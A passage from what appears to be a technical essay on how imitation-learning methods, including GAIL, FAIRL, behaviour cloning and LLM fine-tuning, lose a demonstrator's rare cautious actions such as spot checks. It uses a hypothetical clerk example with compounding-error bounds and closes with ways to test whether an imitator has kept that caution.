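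GAIL can lose a rare action because its policy learns by trial and error from the actions it takes. Suppose the policy currently refers one request in 5,000. In one version of GAIL, the reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimate that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. With an ideal discriminator, the reward would be −0.18 for a referral and −0.69 for an approval, so the imitator would gain by referring more. But 82% of batches of 1,000 requests would contain no referral from which it could learn this. At one referral in 100,000, 99% of batches would contain none. Once chance or an earlier update has pushed the rate that low, little raises it again. However, GAIL's full objective can include a bonus for randomness in the policy, which can lead an imitator to take rare actions more often than its demonstrator did.

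Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the adversarial training but changed the divergence, in a method they named FAIRL. Its reward for a pair is −(P/Q) ln(P/Q), and the average of this reward over the imitator's behaviour equals minus the forward KL. They compared FAIRL with AIRL and behaviour cloning on the four locomotion tasks, using 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. With four demonstrations on a task with a four-legged robot, behaviour cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. They concluded that adversarial methods do better because they match the situations the demonstrator visits, and that the direction of the KL divergence is not the main reason.

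FAIRL is still not a safe choice for rare actions, because its reward depends on the imitator's current policy, and an update that treats the reward as fixed can move the policy the wrong way. If an imitator of Clerk A refers one request in 5,000, P/Q is 5 for referrals and slightly below 1 for approvals. The rewards are then −8.05 for a referral and about 0.0008 for an approval, so the imitator gains by referring even less. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the reward as severely punishing regions where the demonstrator puts more probability than the imitator. They interpret the overall effect as an imitator that starts spread out and moves inwards, which would not help one that already refers too rarely.

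The early experiments do not show which methods keep rare actions. The demonstrators in the locomotion tests were trained systems, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that testing whether mode-seeking helps would require demonstrators with several kinds of behaviour. Ke and colleagues had such demonstrators only in very small problems, such as a three-by-three grid. On larger control tasks, their demonstrators showed only one kind of behaviour, and the researchers mixed some of the task's true reward into the training to make it converge.

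### What a discriminator can detect

The argument that GAIL minimises Jensen-Shannon divergence assumes an ideal discriminator and unlimited data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) studies GANs without those assumptions. A GAN is an image generator trained against a discriminator, and GAIL is based on the same idea.

They consider a discriminator D with p adjustable parameters, which gives each example x a score between 0 and 1. The discriminator tries to maximise the payoff

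E_P[φ(D(x))] + E_Q[φ(1 − D(x))]

where P is the distribution of real examples, Q is the distribution of generated ones, and φ is a function with values between −Δ and Δ. They also assume that small changes to the parameters cause only small changes to the scores. Now draw a random sample from P and let Q be the distribution that gives equal probability to each example in the sample. Arora and colleagues prove that if the sample size is of order p/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the constants for φ, then with high probability no discriminator in the class gains more than ε over random guessing.

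The proof uses the fact that p parameters allow only a limited number of substantially different discriminators. For any one of them, the average score over a large sample is close to its average over P. With a sample of order p/ε², this holds for all of them at once. A generator that produces only the examples in that sample could therefore pass as the full distribution, however many distinct examples P contains. More real examples would not help the discriminator detect this, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

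The theorem shows that a distribution with so few distinct outcomes can pass the test, but not that training will produce one. It also applies less directly to Clerk A than it may seem, because the distribution in the proof is a random sample, and a large random sample of Clerk A's decisions would include referrals at about the right rate. Even a tiny discriminator can distinguish a referral from an approval. The discriminator's limited capacity matters more when caution takes many forms, as when a writer has thousands of ways to express doubt and uses each very rarely.

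For a single rare action, the size of the payoff is a greater obstacle. Suppose an action makes up a share m of the demonstrator's behaviour, and the imitator omits it but reproduces everything else in proportion. Turning P into Q then requires moving only a share m of the probability. Since φ stays between −Δ and Δ, the omission changes any discriminator's payoff by at most 2Δm. If φ(x) = x, as in some image generators, the best possible discriminator gains exactly m by detecting the omission, or 0.001 for Clerk A.

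A gain of this size is hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 demonstrated requests, the share of referrals has a standard deviation of 0.001, which is as large as the gain. If the imitator also differs from the clerk in a way that would let the discriminator gain 0.05, the discriminator will do much better by using that difference. The bound applies equally to Clerk B, whose referrals also make up 0.001 of all pairs. Reverse KL gives an infinite penalty for approving contradictory requests, but an adversarial method with a bounded payoff does not.

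### Missing variety in images, gaits and driving

Most of the direct evidence of mode dropping is historical and comes from small systems. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested image generators with a method based on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, duplicates become likely in a sample of about √N. The test has four steps:

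1. Generate a sample of images.
2. Use a measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and count those that a person would consider duplicates.
4. Repeat, and find the sample size at which at least half the samples contain a duplicate.

A standard face generator, trained on more than 200,000 photographs, needed a sample of about 400 images before duplicates were likely. Arora and Zhang inferred that it could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so memorisation did not explain them. A different design that also learned to map images back to the generator's input needed 1,000 images, which implies about a million faces. When they enlarged only the discriminator, the variety of faces grew roughly in proportion before levelling off, in agreement with the theory.

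Arora and Zhang acknowledge that a generator would also fail the test if it produced one face 10% of the time and had enormous variety otherwise. The test detects repetition but doesn't show which faces are missing. A similar count of repeated decisions would barely change if an imitator of Clerk A never referred, because nearly all of the clerk's decisions are approvals anyway.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in simulated walking. They trained 60 controllers to make a two-legged figure walk forwards and backwards at various speeds, and took 20 demonstrations from each. The controllers had developed idiosyncratic gaits. Plain GAIL blended different gaits and, according to the paper, showed "dramatically less diversity" than their own method, which gave the policy and the discriminator a summary of the demonstration being imitated. The paper supports this comparison with a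 video but no measurement.

The blending of gaits in this experiment may have come partly from missing information, as with a clerk's unrecorded phone calls, and only partly from the adversarial objective. Each controller keeps the same gait for a whole demonstration, but the plain GAIL imitator had no input that indicated which gait to follow. Also, none of the 60 gaits was rare in the way Clerk A's referrals are, since each controller supplied an equal share of the demonstrations, about 1.7%.

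To test a self-driving car safely, engineers surround it with simulated drivers, who should make unusual moves about as often as real drivers do. Igl and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, state that adversarial imitation matches distributions in principle but is prone to mode dropping in practice. They tested imitators on a simple problem with two goals and on a large set of recorded traffic, and they report that GAIL fell short of distributional realism. They also criticize most benchmarks for using demonstrations with only one mode and measuring only reward.

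Igl and colleagues warn that efforts to restore the variety can produce an imitator that ignores the situation. A common approach infers a driver's "type" from the complete recording, trains the imitator to act according to that type, and then draws types at random when the imitator is in use. In their example, lights are red half the time, and drivers stop at red lights and go at green ones, except for a small share who are not paying attention. The inferred type might record only whether the driver stopped, and the imitator could then reproduce every recording while ignoring the light. When types are drawn at random, it goes at a red light or stops at a green one half the time. It still stops as often overall as the recorded drivers did, just as an imitator of Clerk B can match the clerk's referral rate by referring requests at random.

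### More fine-tuning data for language models

More recently, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked whether a language model's lack of variety persists as it trains on more human responses. They used supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning that starts from an existing model and continues its training with log loss on chosen examples.

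They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. If response a has probability π(a), this chance is Σ π(a)². The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A value above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a value below 1 means it is too varied.

One experiment used three large opinion surveys and four models with roughly two to four billion parameters. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and a survey question with a list of answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth began close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, raising the ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 fine-tuning examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every combination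 of model and survey.

A second experiment used human solutions to programming problems. Two programs are rarely identical, so Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar their structures were instead of counting exact matches. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote more varied programs than humans did and two wrote less varied ones, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

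They also explain why small samples don't always reduce variety. Sampling variation between training runs raises the expected collision probability, even when the model is right on average, but a model's starting point can raise or lower it. In tests with two artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes in each language and found both too little and too much variety. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is never more than the square root of the forward KL, so it must close as the model approaches the human distribution.

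This is good evidence that a general lack of variety is not a permanent property of training with log loss. It is much weaker evidence about rare actions, because squaring makes a small probability negligible. Clerk A's collision probability is 0.999² + 0.001², or 0.998002. An imitator that never refers has a collision probability of 1, so R is 1.002. By this measure, the imitator's variety almost matches Clerk A's, although its retention ratio for referrals is 0 and its forward KL is infinite.

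The study's other measures are too coarse for the same purpose. One is total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. Full fine-tuning greatly reduced the median distance in the survey experiment, to between 0.057 and 0.109, but completely losing an answer that one person in 1,000 gives would add only about 0.001. Skobelev and colleagues also rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only the listed answers, so their survey results leave out any tendency to decline a question unless declining was listed.

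### When a rare action is a mistake

Some rare actions are mistakes, and an imitator is better off without them. Hudson and colleagues argued this using a simulated hopping robot. They collected 200 demonstrations from a trained controller, which scored 639 out of a possible 1,000 on average, and 100 from a controller that acted at random and scored almost nothing. They then trained a Gaussian behaviour-cloning policy and their own method, Adversarial Behavioral Cloning (ABC), whose discriminator learns which actions are typical of each recorded situation.

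| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained controller only | 631 | 622 |
| Trained and random controllers | 10 | 527 |

The scores are averages over five trials. Random actions shift the average action in a situation but not the most common one, which is why ABC kept most of its performance and behaviour cloning lost nearly all of its own.

The result supports mode-seeking training when a data set contains junk, but it is weaker evidence for using it when a competent demonstrator occasionally slips. A third of the demonstrations were random, far more than occasional error would produce. Behaviour cloning also failed partly because its Gaussian policy had to average the random actions with the others. A more flexible policy could have represented the two kinds of action separately, although it would still have copied the random ones as often as they appeared in the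 data.

Ke and colleagues give a broader argument for dropping modes. If a demonstrator passes an obstacle on either side, an imitator that always goes left loses nothing that matters for the task. When an imitator cannot reproduce everything the demonstrator does, they prefer that it repeat only behaviour the demonstrator has shown to be safe. This is convincing for left and right, which are substitutes for each other, but approving a request is not a substitute for checking it.

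Spot checks can also have value that isn't visible in any single decision. If someone submits 5,000 fraudulent requests that look ordinary, Clerk A has a 99.3% chance of referring at least one of them. An imitator that never refers has no chance, and once the fraudster learns this, nothing deters them from submitting 5,000 more. An imitator with a retention ratio of 0.2, which refers one request in 5,000, still has a 63% chance of referring at least one.

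Training does not distinguish a clerk's mistakes from deliberate spot checks. Suppose Clerk A refers one ordinary request in 1,000 as a spot check and rejects another one in 1,000 by pressing the wrong button. Any method that removes one of these actions because it is rare will tend to remove the other. Putting these requests back in the clerk's queue unannounced would not separate them either, because the clerk would approve nearly all of both kinds the second time. The office would have to ask the clerk which actions were intended before choosing a training method that discards rare ones.

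## How an imitator loses caution that belongs to rarely visited situations

An imitator of Clerk B can lose the clerk's caution because its training records contain no contradictory documents, as happens in 37% of data sets with 1,000 requests. Every decision in those records is an approval, so the imitator will probably approve contradictory documents too. If all such imitators do, and those trained on the other 63% of data sets all learn to refer contradictory documents, the average referral rate for those documents is 63%, compared with 100% for the clerk.

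Imitators of Clerk A don't have this bias, because those that refer too often balance those that refer too rarely. But Clerk B already refers every contradictory request, so no imitator can refer more of them than Clerk B does and offset the imitators that never refer them.

How much caution the imitator loses depends on how it guesses. If it chooses at random between approving and referring an unfamiliar request, the average rate rises to 82%. If it refers every unfamiliar request, the rate is 100%, but it will also refer harmless ones, such as the first invoice in a new layout. A neural network normally has no special rule for unfamiliar requests and extrapolates from those in its training data. An order and an invoice with different totals look much like an order and an invoice with the same total, which the clerk nearly always approved.

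A larger data set soon solves the problem for a single rare situation. With 3,000 requests, the chance that none of them includes contradictory documents falls to 5%.

### Missing mass

Offices usually face many kinds of rare trouble. Suppose 1% of requests need a referral, but for 100 different reasons, each of which applies to one request in 10,000. After 10,000 recorded requests, about 37 of the 100 kinds will still be absent from the records. Together they make up 0.37% of all requests, and this is the missing mass. If requests arrive independently, its expected value after N of them is

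expected missing mass = Σ d(s) × (1 − d(s))^N

where the sum runs over all situations. A situation contributes most to this sum when it arises about once in N requests. Much commoner situations almost always appear in the records, and much rarer ones add little probability even when they are absent. Clerk B's contradictory documents are at this worst point when the office has 1,000 requests.

Of every 10,000 requests, the clerk would have referred 100, and an imitator that approves whatever is unfamiliar would approve about 37 of those. Its retention ratio is therefore about 0.63. Clerk B's imitators also averaged 0.63, but each one had either kept the habit or lost it entirely. With 100 kinds of trouble, nearly every imitator loses the clerk's caution for about a third of them.

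An office cannot calculate the missing mass directly, because it doesn't know how frequent unrecorded situations are. The Good-Turing estimate instead uses the share of records whose situation occurs exactly once. If one record is removed at random, this share is the chance that its situation appears nowhere else in the set. It is therefore also an estimate of the chance that the next request will involve a new situation. In the example, about 37 of the 100 kinds of trouble will occur exactly once in 10,000 requests, so the estimate is 0.37%, which matches the true value.

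The same argument works for caution alone. If the clerk handles every kind of request consistently, the office can count the situations that appear only once in the records and that the clerk referred. That count divided by the number of records estimates how often the imitator will meet an unrecorded situation in which the clerk would have been cautious.

The estimate depends on how the office groups its requests. If it treats every request as a separate situation, each situation occurs once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. The estimate is also a poor guide to any single dangerous situation. Only situations that occur exactly once in the records add to it, so when Clerk B's contradictory documents are absent from the records, they add nothing, although their true frequency is 0.1%. A low estimate means that unrecorded situations are probably rare in total, but one of them could still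 matter a great deal.

### One wrong approval that leads to others

These calculations assume that the imitator's decisions do not affect which requests arrive. Suppose instead that a fraudster is testing the office, and that approving one contradictory request raises the share of such requests from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 from then on. Clerk B never approves one, so contradictory requests remain 1 in 1,000 in the clerk's records.

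Consider an imitator that approves every contradictory request. At request t, it has not yet made a mistake with probability 0.999^(t−1), and the share is still 1 in 1,000. Otherwise the share is 1 in 10. The probability of a wrong approval at request t is therefore

0.999^(t−1) × 0.001 + (1 − 0.999^(t−1)) × 0.1

Adding this up over all requests gives the expected number of wrong approvals. The table compares this number with the one an analyst would predict from the frequencies in the clerk's records.

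| Requests handled | Predicted from the clerk's records | Expected when the imitator is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 114 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 901 |

The change in the share of contradictory requests is the covariate shift, and the wrong approvals that follow from it are the compounding error. At first, their total grows roughly with the square of the number of requests, because a longer run leaves more time for the first mistake to happen and for its consequences to add up. Once almost every run contains a mistake, the total grows by about 100 for every 1,000 requests.

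A short trial could easily miss the problem. In 37% of runs of 1,000 requests, no contradictory request arrives and the imitator makes no mistakes. The other 63% contain an average of 59 wrong approvals.

Keeping part of the caution prevents more wrong approvals than one would expect from the retention ratio. An imitator that refers 600 of every 1,000 contradictory requests makes about 7 wrong approvals in 1,000 requests, a fifth as many as an imitator that refers none. It takes longer to make its first mistake, and it still refers more than half of the contradictory requests after that.

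Errors stay small if the office recovers. Suppose each wrong approval raises the share to 1 in 10 for only the next ten requests, perhaps because the bank blocks the fraudster. The imitator that always approves then makes about 3 wrong approvals in 1,000 requests and 6 in 2,000. That is nearly three times the number predicted from the clerk's records, but the total grows only in proportion to the number of requests.

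Foster and colleagues describe a standard measure of recovery, the most reward a demonstrator could expect to lose by making one wrong move and then behaving as usual. If the office loses one point for every wrong approval, this measure is 1 for Clerk B even when the fraudster never gives up, because the clerk would refer all the later attempts. An imitator that lacks the clerk's habit would keep losing points, so a mistake that the demonstrator easily recovers from can lose the imitator a lot of reward.

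The imitator's accuracy on the clerk's records cannot reveal any of this, because it is the same whichever version of the office the imitator later works in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that control machines, states that a policy with low imitation error can still fail when it acts on its own, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it then encounters.

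### How the loss can grow with the length of a task

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how much reward an imitator can lose to unrecorded situations. In their setting, |S| is the number of possible situations, H is the number of steps in a task, and N is the number of complete demonstrations, each H steps long. Every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the imitator never sees. The imitator copies the demonstrator wherever it has a record and does something arbitrary elsewhere. They prove that if the demonstrator is deterministic, its expected total reward exceeds the imitator's average by at most a constant times

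|S|H²/N

The argument has three steps:

1. At any one step of the task, the expected missing mass is at most about |S|/N.
2. The chance that the imitator has met an unrecorded situation by step t is therefore at most about t|S|/N.
3. At worst, the imitator then never recovers and loses a full point at every later step. Adding t|S|/N over all H steps gives a total proportional to |S|H²/N.

A task that is twice as long may therefore need four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

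When the demonstrator is random, like Clerk A, the imitator's estimate of each probability will be slightly wrong, but Rajaraman and colleagues show that these errors cancel out on average. Their proof uses an imitator that puts the demonstrations in some order and, in each situation at each step, copies the action from the first demonstration that visited it. Averaged over data sets, this imitator earns the same reward as one that acts according to the recorded frequencies. They compare it with a second version that draws a fresh action from the demonstrator's own policy when no demonstration visited the situation. Each of the second version's actions is a draw from that policy, so on average it does as well as the demonstrator. The two versions behave differently only in runs that reach an unrecorded situation, so all of the average loss comes from those runs. The resulting bound is |S|H²/N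 with an extra factor of log N.

This applies to the average over many data sets, but an office usually has only one. Foster and colleagues prove that with a random demonstrator, an individual imitator's shortfall can be much larger than the average. In the worst case it shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, and there is at least a constant chance of a shortfall that large.

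Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on |S|H²/N in every task. In the task they construct for the proof, the demonstrator's action always leads to a situation drawn at random, while any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Most situations have probability 1/(N + 1), so each is missing from about 37% of data sets. The result holds even if the imitator can question the demonstrator during its own attempts, because it learns nothing useful after reaching the dead end.

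Knowing how actions lead from one situation to the next can reduce the loss. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method called MIMIC-MD, which divides the demonstrations into two halves and copies the demonstrator's action in every situation that appears in the first half. In the remaining situations, it chooses actions so that runs that have left the first half's records reach each situation, and take each action there, about as often as such runs do in the second half. Its loss is at most of the order |S|H^(3/2)/N, which is smaller by a factor of ten for a task of 100 steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method can run in reasonable time and that no method can improve on the exponent 3/2 in general. The paper explains the gain with the example of a car that leaves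 the road, where an imitator that knows where its steering will take it can plan a way back to situations that the demonstrator recorded.

This knowledge is less useful to an office whose decisions do not influence later requests. Such an office cannot steer back to a familiar situation, and it cannot infer from the frequency of contradictory requests that the clerk would refer them.

All these bounds concern expected reward, but they hold for any reward between 0 and 1, so an analyst could try to apply them to caution by setting the reward to 1 for every contradictory request referred and 0 for everything else. With two situations (ordinary and contradictory), one request per demonstration and N = 1,000, the bound and its constant then guarantee an average retention ratio of at least 0.11, while the true average is 0.63. With 1,000 requests per demonstration, the clerk refers one contradictory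 request per demonstration on average, and the bound guarantees nothing until there are almost 900,000 demonstrations. The theory explains how the loss can grow, but it is far too pessimistic to predict how much caution a particular imitator will keep.

### When a longer task does no extra harm

The H² in this bound depends on Rajaraman and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrator may follow a different policy at every step, which rarely holds in practice. Under this assumption, the imitator must learn each step separately, so it learns nothing from a contradictory document that arrives twelfth in a demonstration about how to handle one that arrives thirteenth. A neural network normally applies the same policy at every step, so it can learn from both.

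For this case, Foster and colleagues prove a bound for behaviour cloning with log loss that does not mention H. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the imitator's model can represent its policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall in reward is at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) ÷ n

Here R is the largest total reward a task can give, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. A longer task needs no more demonstrations if R stays the same and the model does not need to be more complex.

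Compounding error disappears from this bound because Foster and colleagues measure how likely the imitator and the demonstrator are to disagree at least once during a whole run. This probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because until the first disagreement they take the same actions and face the same situations. In the fraud example, the imitator that always approves would disagree with Clerk B at least once in 63% of runs of 1,000 requests, whether the clerk or the imitator handles them. The extra contradictory requests don't change this figure because they arrive only after the imitator's first mistake. If training makes any disagreement unlikely, later errors that build on one are unlikely too.

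The fraud example is consistent with the theorem, because an imitator that disagrees with its demonstrator in 63% of runs has not learned the policy well. Ten demonstrations of 1,000 requests each would almost certainly contain a contradictory request, and longer demonstrations would contain more of them, so a longer task need not be harder to learn. But the theorem assumes that the imitator's task is as long as the demonstrations. If an office records runs of 1,000 requests and then lets the imitator handle 100,000 in a row, the imitator has far more chances to make a first mistake.

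Foster and colleagues tested the theorem by training neural networks to imitate other trained networks of the same design, so the imitator could always represent the demonstrator's policy. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task on a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did on a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

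Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when the model cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. They measure the distance between two policies by comparing the whole runs they produce. For runs of H steps, they prove that even if the model contains a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator is only ε², training with log loss can select one whose squared distance is of the order ε²H, up to a fixed maximum. With ε² = 0.001, the squared distance could be close to the maximum in runs of about 1,000 steps. They also prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this growth in general. Other objectives can, but the known ones are impractical to compute.

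This can happen when an input is missing, such as the clerk's unrecorded phone calls. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on tasks in which the imitator sees only part of the situation. Behaviour cloning got much worse as these tasks became longer, whereas Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar tasks with nothing hidden. The paper suggests that a model's inability to represent the demonstrator may contribute more to compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations does. The two results come from separate sets of experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed. For Clerk B's contradictory documents, a shortage of records is still enough by itself to cause the loss of caution, and more records would fix it.

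The demonstrator's own slips can also make long tasks harder to learn. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a demonstrator who does something unintended with probability η at every step, and an imitator that should match the intended policy. They prove that for a task of H steps, the number of demonstrations needed from a fixed data set can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), even if the imitator knows how often the slips happen and what they look like. With η = 1%, this factor is about 3 for 100 steps and nearly 24,000 for 1,000 steps. If one slip ruins the rest of a run, only demonstrations without slips show how to handle the later steps, and the chance that a demonstration has no slips is (1 − η)^H. The number needed grows far more slowly if the imitator can ask the demonstrator about situations that the imitator itself reaches.

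However, slips can sometimes help an imitator. If Clerk B once approved a contradictory request by accident and then referred the many attempts that followed, the records would contain plenty of examples of the situation that an imitator is likely to cause.

### Steering, speed and other continuous actions

The reassuring result for log loss does not apply to actions that vary continuously, such as steering or braking, because the result relies on the imitator matching the demonstrator's actions exactly most of the time. An imitator can learn to steer to within a thousandth of a degree of the demonstrator and still almost never choose exactly the same angle.

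Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that such small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially with time, both when the system runs without control and when the demonstrator controls it. The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in the situation produces only a small change in its action.

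They construct a family of such tasks in which an imitator can get its error on the demonstrator's own situations down to the order of ε by training on enough demonstrations. But whatever the training method, there is a task in the family where the imitator's error when it is in charge is at least of the order

1.05^H × ε

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator's policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps. They also prove that the errors do not come only from a few very bad runs, since an error of this order occurs with at least a constant probability.

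The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the imitator is controlling. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it would be a poor imitation. An imitator that copies the demonstrator closely will destabilise one of the systems, and its small errors will then grow at every step.

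The result holds under specific conditions:

- The imitator learns only from the demonstrations. It doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and cannot experiment.
- Its policy is smooth and depends only on the current situation.
- If it adds random variation to its actions, the amount does not depend on the situation.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction no longer works if the imitator drops any of the restrictions on its policy. But allowing more general randomness does not fully remove the problem. They prove that, for a broad class of smooth, random policies, the error on some tasks either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the demonstrator's own situations. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. However, plain behaviour cloning keeps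 the error under control if the demonstrator stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

That last condition is a problem for learning caution from a careful person. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane rarely demonstrates how to return from its edge. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding noise during some demonstrations can supply the missing examples, because the demonstrator has to correct the resulting errors.

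They also analyse action chunking, in which the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the situation again. They prove that long enough chunks keep the imitator's behaviour stable if the system is stable without control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares how fast the imitator's error grows in a different theoretical setting. Over H steps, the error can grow as fast as 2^H if the imitator chooses one action at a time, but no faster than about (k + 1)^(H/k) if it chooses chunks of k actions. For 40 steps, that is a factor of about a trillion without chunks and 59,000 with chunks of eight. An imitator that chooses every action separately but bases it on an earlier situation gets the same improvement, so the benefit doesn't depend on making fewer decisions.

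Both approaches can delay a cautious response. If a pedestrian steps into the road just after a car has chosen its next eight actions, the car will not react until it has finished them. Chunking may reduce gradual drift into unfamiliar situations but make the imitator slower to respond to sudden danger.

The lower bounds by Simchowitz and colleagues describe the worst task in a family, and most driving or robotics tasks are probably not that hard. In their simulations of a system designed to be difficult, behaviour cloning's errors did compound strongly. Random or zero control signals produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable and those errors did not build up. Policies that allowed more complex randomness did better than plain behaviour cloning, and chunking improved them further.

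Dividing a continuous action into bands makes it discrete, but rounding each action to the nearest band introduces an error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the loss in general is at least of the order H times the sum of this rounding error and the error from having a limited number of demonstrations. More demonstrations reduce only the second error. If the speed bands are wide, rounding might erase a driver's slight slowing near a school.

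### How a dropped check leads to unfamiliar situations

Some situations are rare in the records because the demonstrator's caution prevents them. If an imitator drops that caution, it will encounter these situations more often than the demonstrator did, and it will have few or no examples of how to handle them.

Suppose a clerk refers one in 1,000 ordinary requests as a spot check, like Clerk A, and every request with contradictory documents, like Clerk B. Occasionally an error enters the supplier files. When the supervisor receives a referral, they also review the files and correct any error. If an error remains for 5,000 requests, contradictory documents begin to arrive.

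When the clerk handles the requests, an error survives for 5,000 requests with probability 0.999^5000, or 0.7%. The probability is 37% with an imitator that makes one spot check in 5,000 requests, a retention ratio of 0.2, and 100% with an imitator that makes none. The two imitators therefore face errors that have lasted this long 55 times and about 150 times as often as the clerk did.

The imitator is also unlikely to have learned what to do next. If an error occurs once in 50,000 requests on average, the chance that a set of 10,000 recorded requests contains one that lasted long enough to cause trouble is about 0.1%. Contradictory documents will therefore almost certainly be part of the missing mass, unless they also arrive for some other reason. The imitator will then probably approve them, and if each approval attracts more, the errors will compound as they did in the fraud example.

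This can happen even when imitators make spot checks at the right rate on average. When each imitator is trained on 1,000 ordinary requests, 37% of them never make a spot check, so they let every error survive. Averaged over all the imitators, an error survives for 5,000 requests with probability 37%, compared with 0.7% for the clerk. Imitators that check too often cannot make up for those that never check, because even one check in 1,000 already catches nearly every error in time. In the theorem by Rajaraman and colleagues, errors in the learned rate did not affect the average reward because the imitator learned each step separately, so omitting a check at one step did not mean omitting it at every other step. Here a single learned rate applies to all 5,000 requests.

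An imitator that has learned both habits perfectly can also end up in this position if it always takes the most probable action, because that removes only the spot checks. It will then need to refer contradictory documents about 150 times as often as the clerk did, so a small weakness in that habit will do much more harm than the clerk's records would suggest.

The effect is this large because errors stay hidden for 5,000 requests before they cause trouble. If contradictory documents arrived from when an error appeared until the supervisor corrected it, they would keep arriving for about 1,000 requests under the clerk and 5,000 under the imitator that checks a fifth as often. The imitator would then face about 5 times as many contradictory requests as the clerk, instead of 55 times, and the clerk's records would be more likely to include examples of them.

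Because an error causes trouble only after a delay, a more careful clerk leaves even fewer examples of that trouble. If the clerk made two spot checks per 1,000 requests instead of one, only about one error in 22,000 would go uncaught long enough to cause trouble. An imitator that lost the checks would still face that trouble after every error.

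## Measuring what caution an imitator has kept

An office can check its imitator with three tests. An *ordinary test* gives the imitator common requests from the clerk's records, a *rare-case test* gives it unusual requests chosen for the purpose, and an *own-run test* puts it in charge and follows what happens. It makes sense to run them in this order, because own-run tests require the most resources and their failures are hard to interpret without the other results.

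### The ordinary test

The office takes ordinary requests that the clerk handled and that were not used in training, and records the imitator's decision on each. The office should run the imitator exactly as it will run in use. If the working system always takes the most probable action, a test that samples from the learned probabilities will include referrals that customers would never get.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. The method removes identifying details from past conversations, keeps the earlier part of each one fixed, has the model under test generate the next response, and audits that response. Conversations in which the model uses tools are the hardest to replay, because a faithful replay may require reconstructing outside information that has since changed.

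Measuring how often an imitator takes a rare action requires a large sample. If the imitator refers cases at Clerk A's rate of 0.1%, the office needs about 3,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one referral (0.999^3000 is just under 0.05). If it sees none in 3,000, the imitator probably refers less often than the clerk. Seeing one is only weak evidence that the imitator has kept the clerk's rate, because an imitator with a retention ratio of 0.2 has a 45% chance of making at least one referral in 3,000 decisions.

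To tell a rate of p₀ = 0.1% from one of p₁ = 0.05%, the usual normal approximation gives

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

or about 26,000 decisions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The office would then be comparing about 26 expected referrals with 13.

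This calculation treats the clerk's rate as known. If the office has to estimate it too, it needs about 47,000 decisions each from the clerk and the imitator. Ten referrals in 10,000 records are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%, so the clerk's rate may be the less certain of the two rates in a retention ratio.

An office that can read the imitator's referral probabilities needs far fewer requests, because it can average those probabilities instead of waiting for referrals. They also help to locate the fault. If the probabilities are close to 0.001 but the imitator never refers, the fault is in the rule for choosing actions. If they are far below 0.001, the imitator lost the caution in training.

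### The rare-case test

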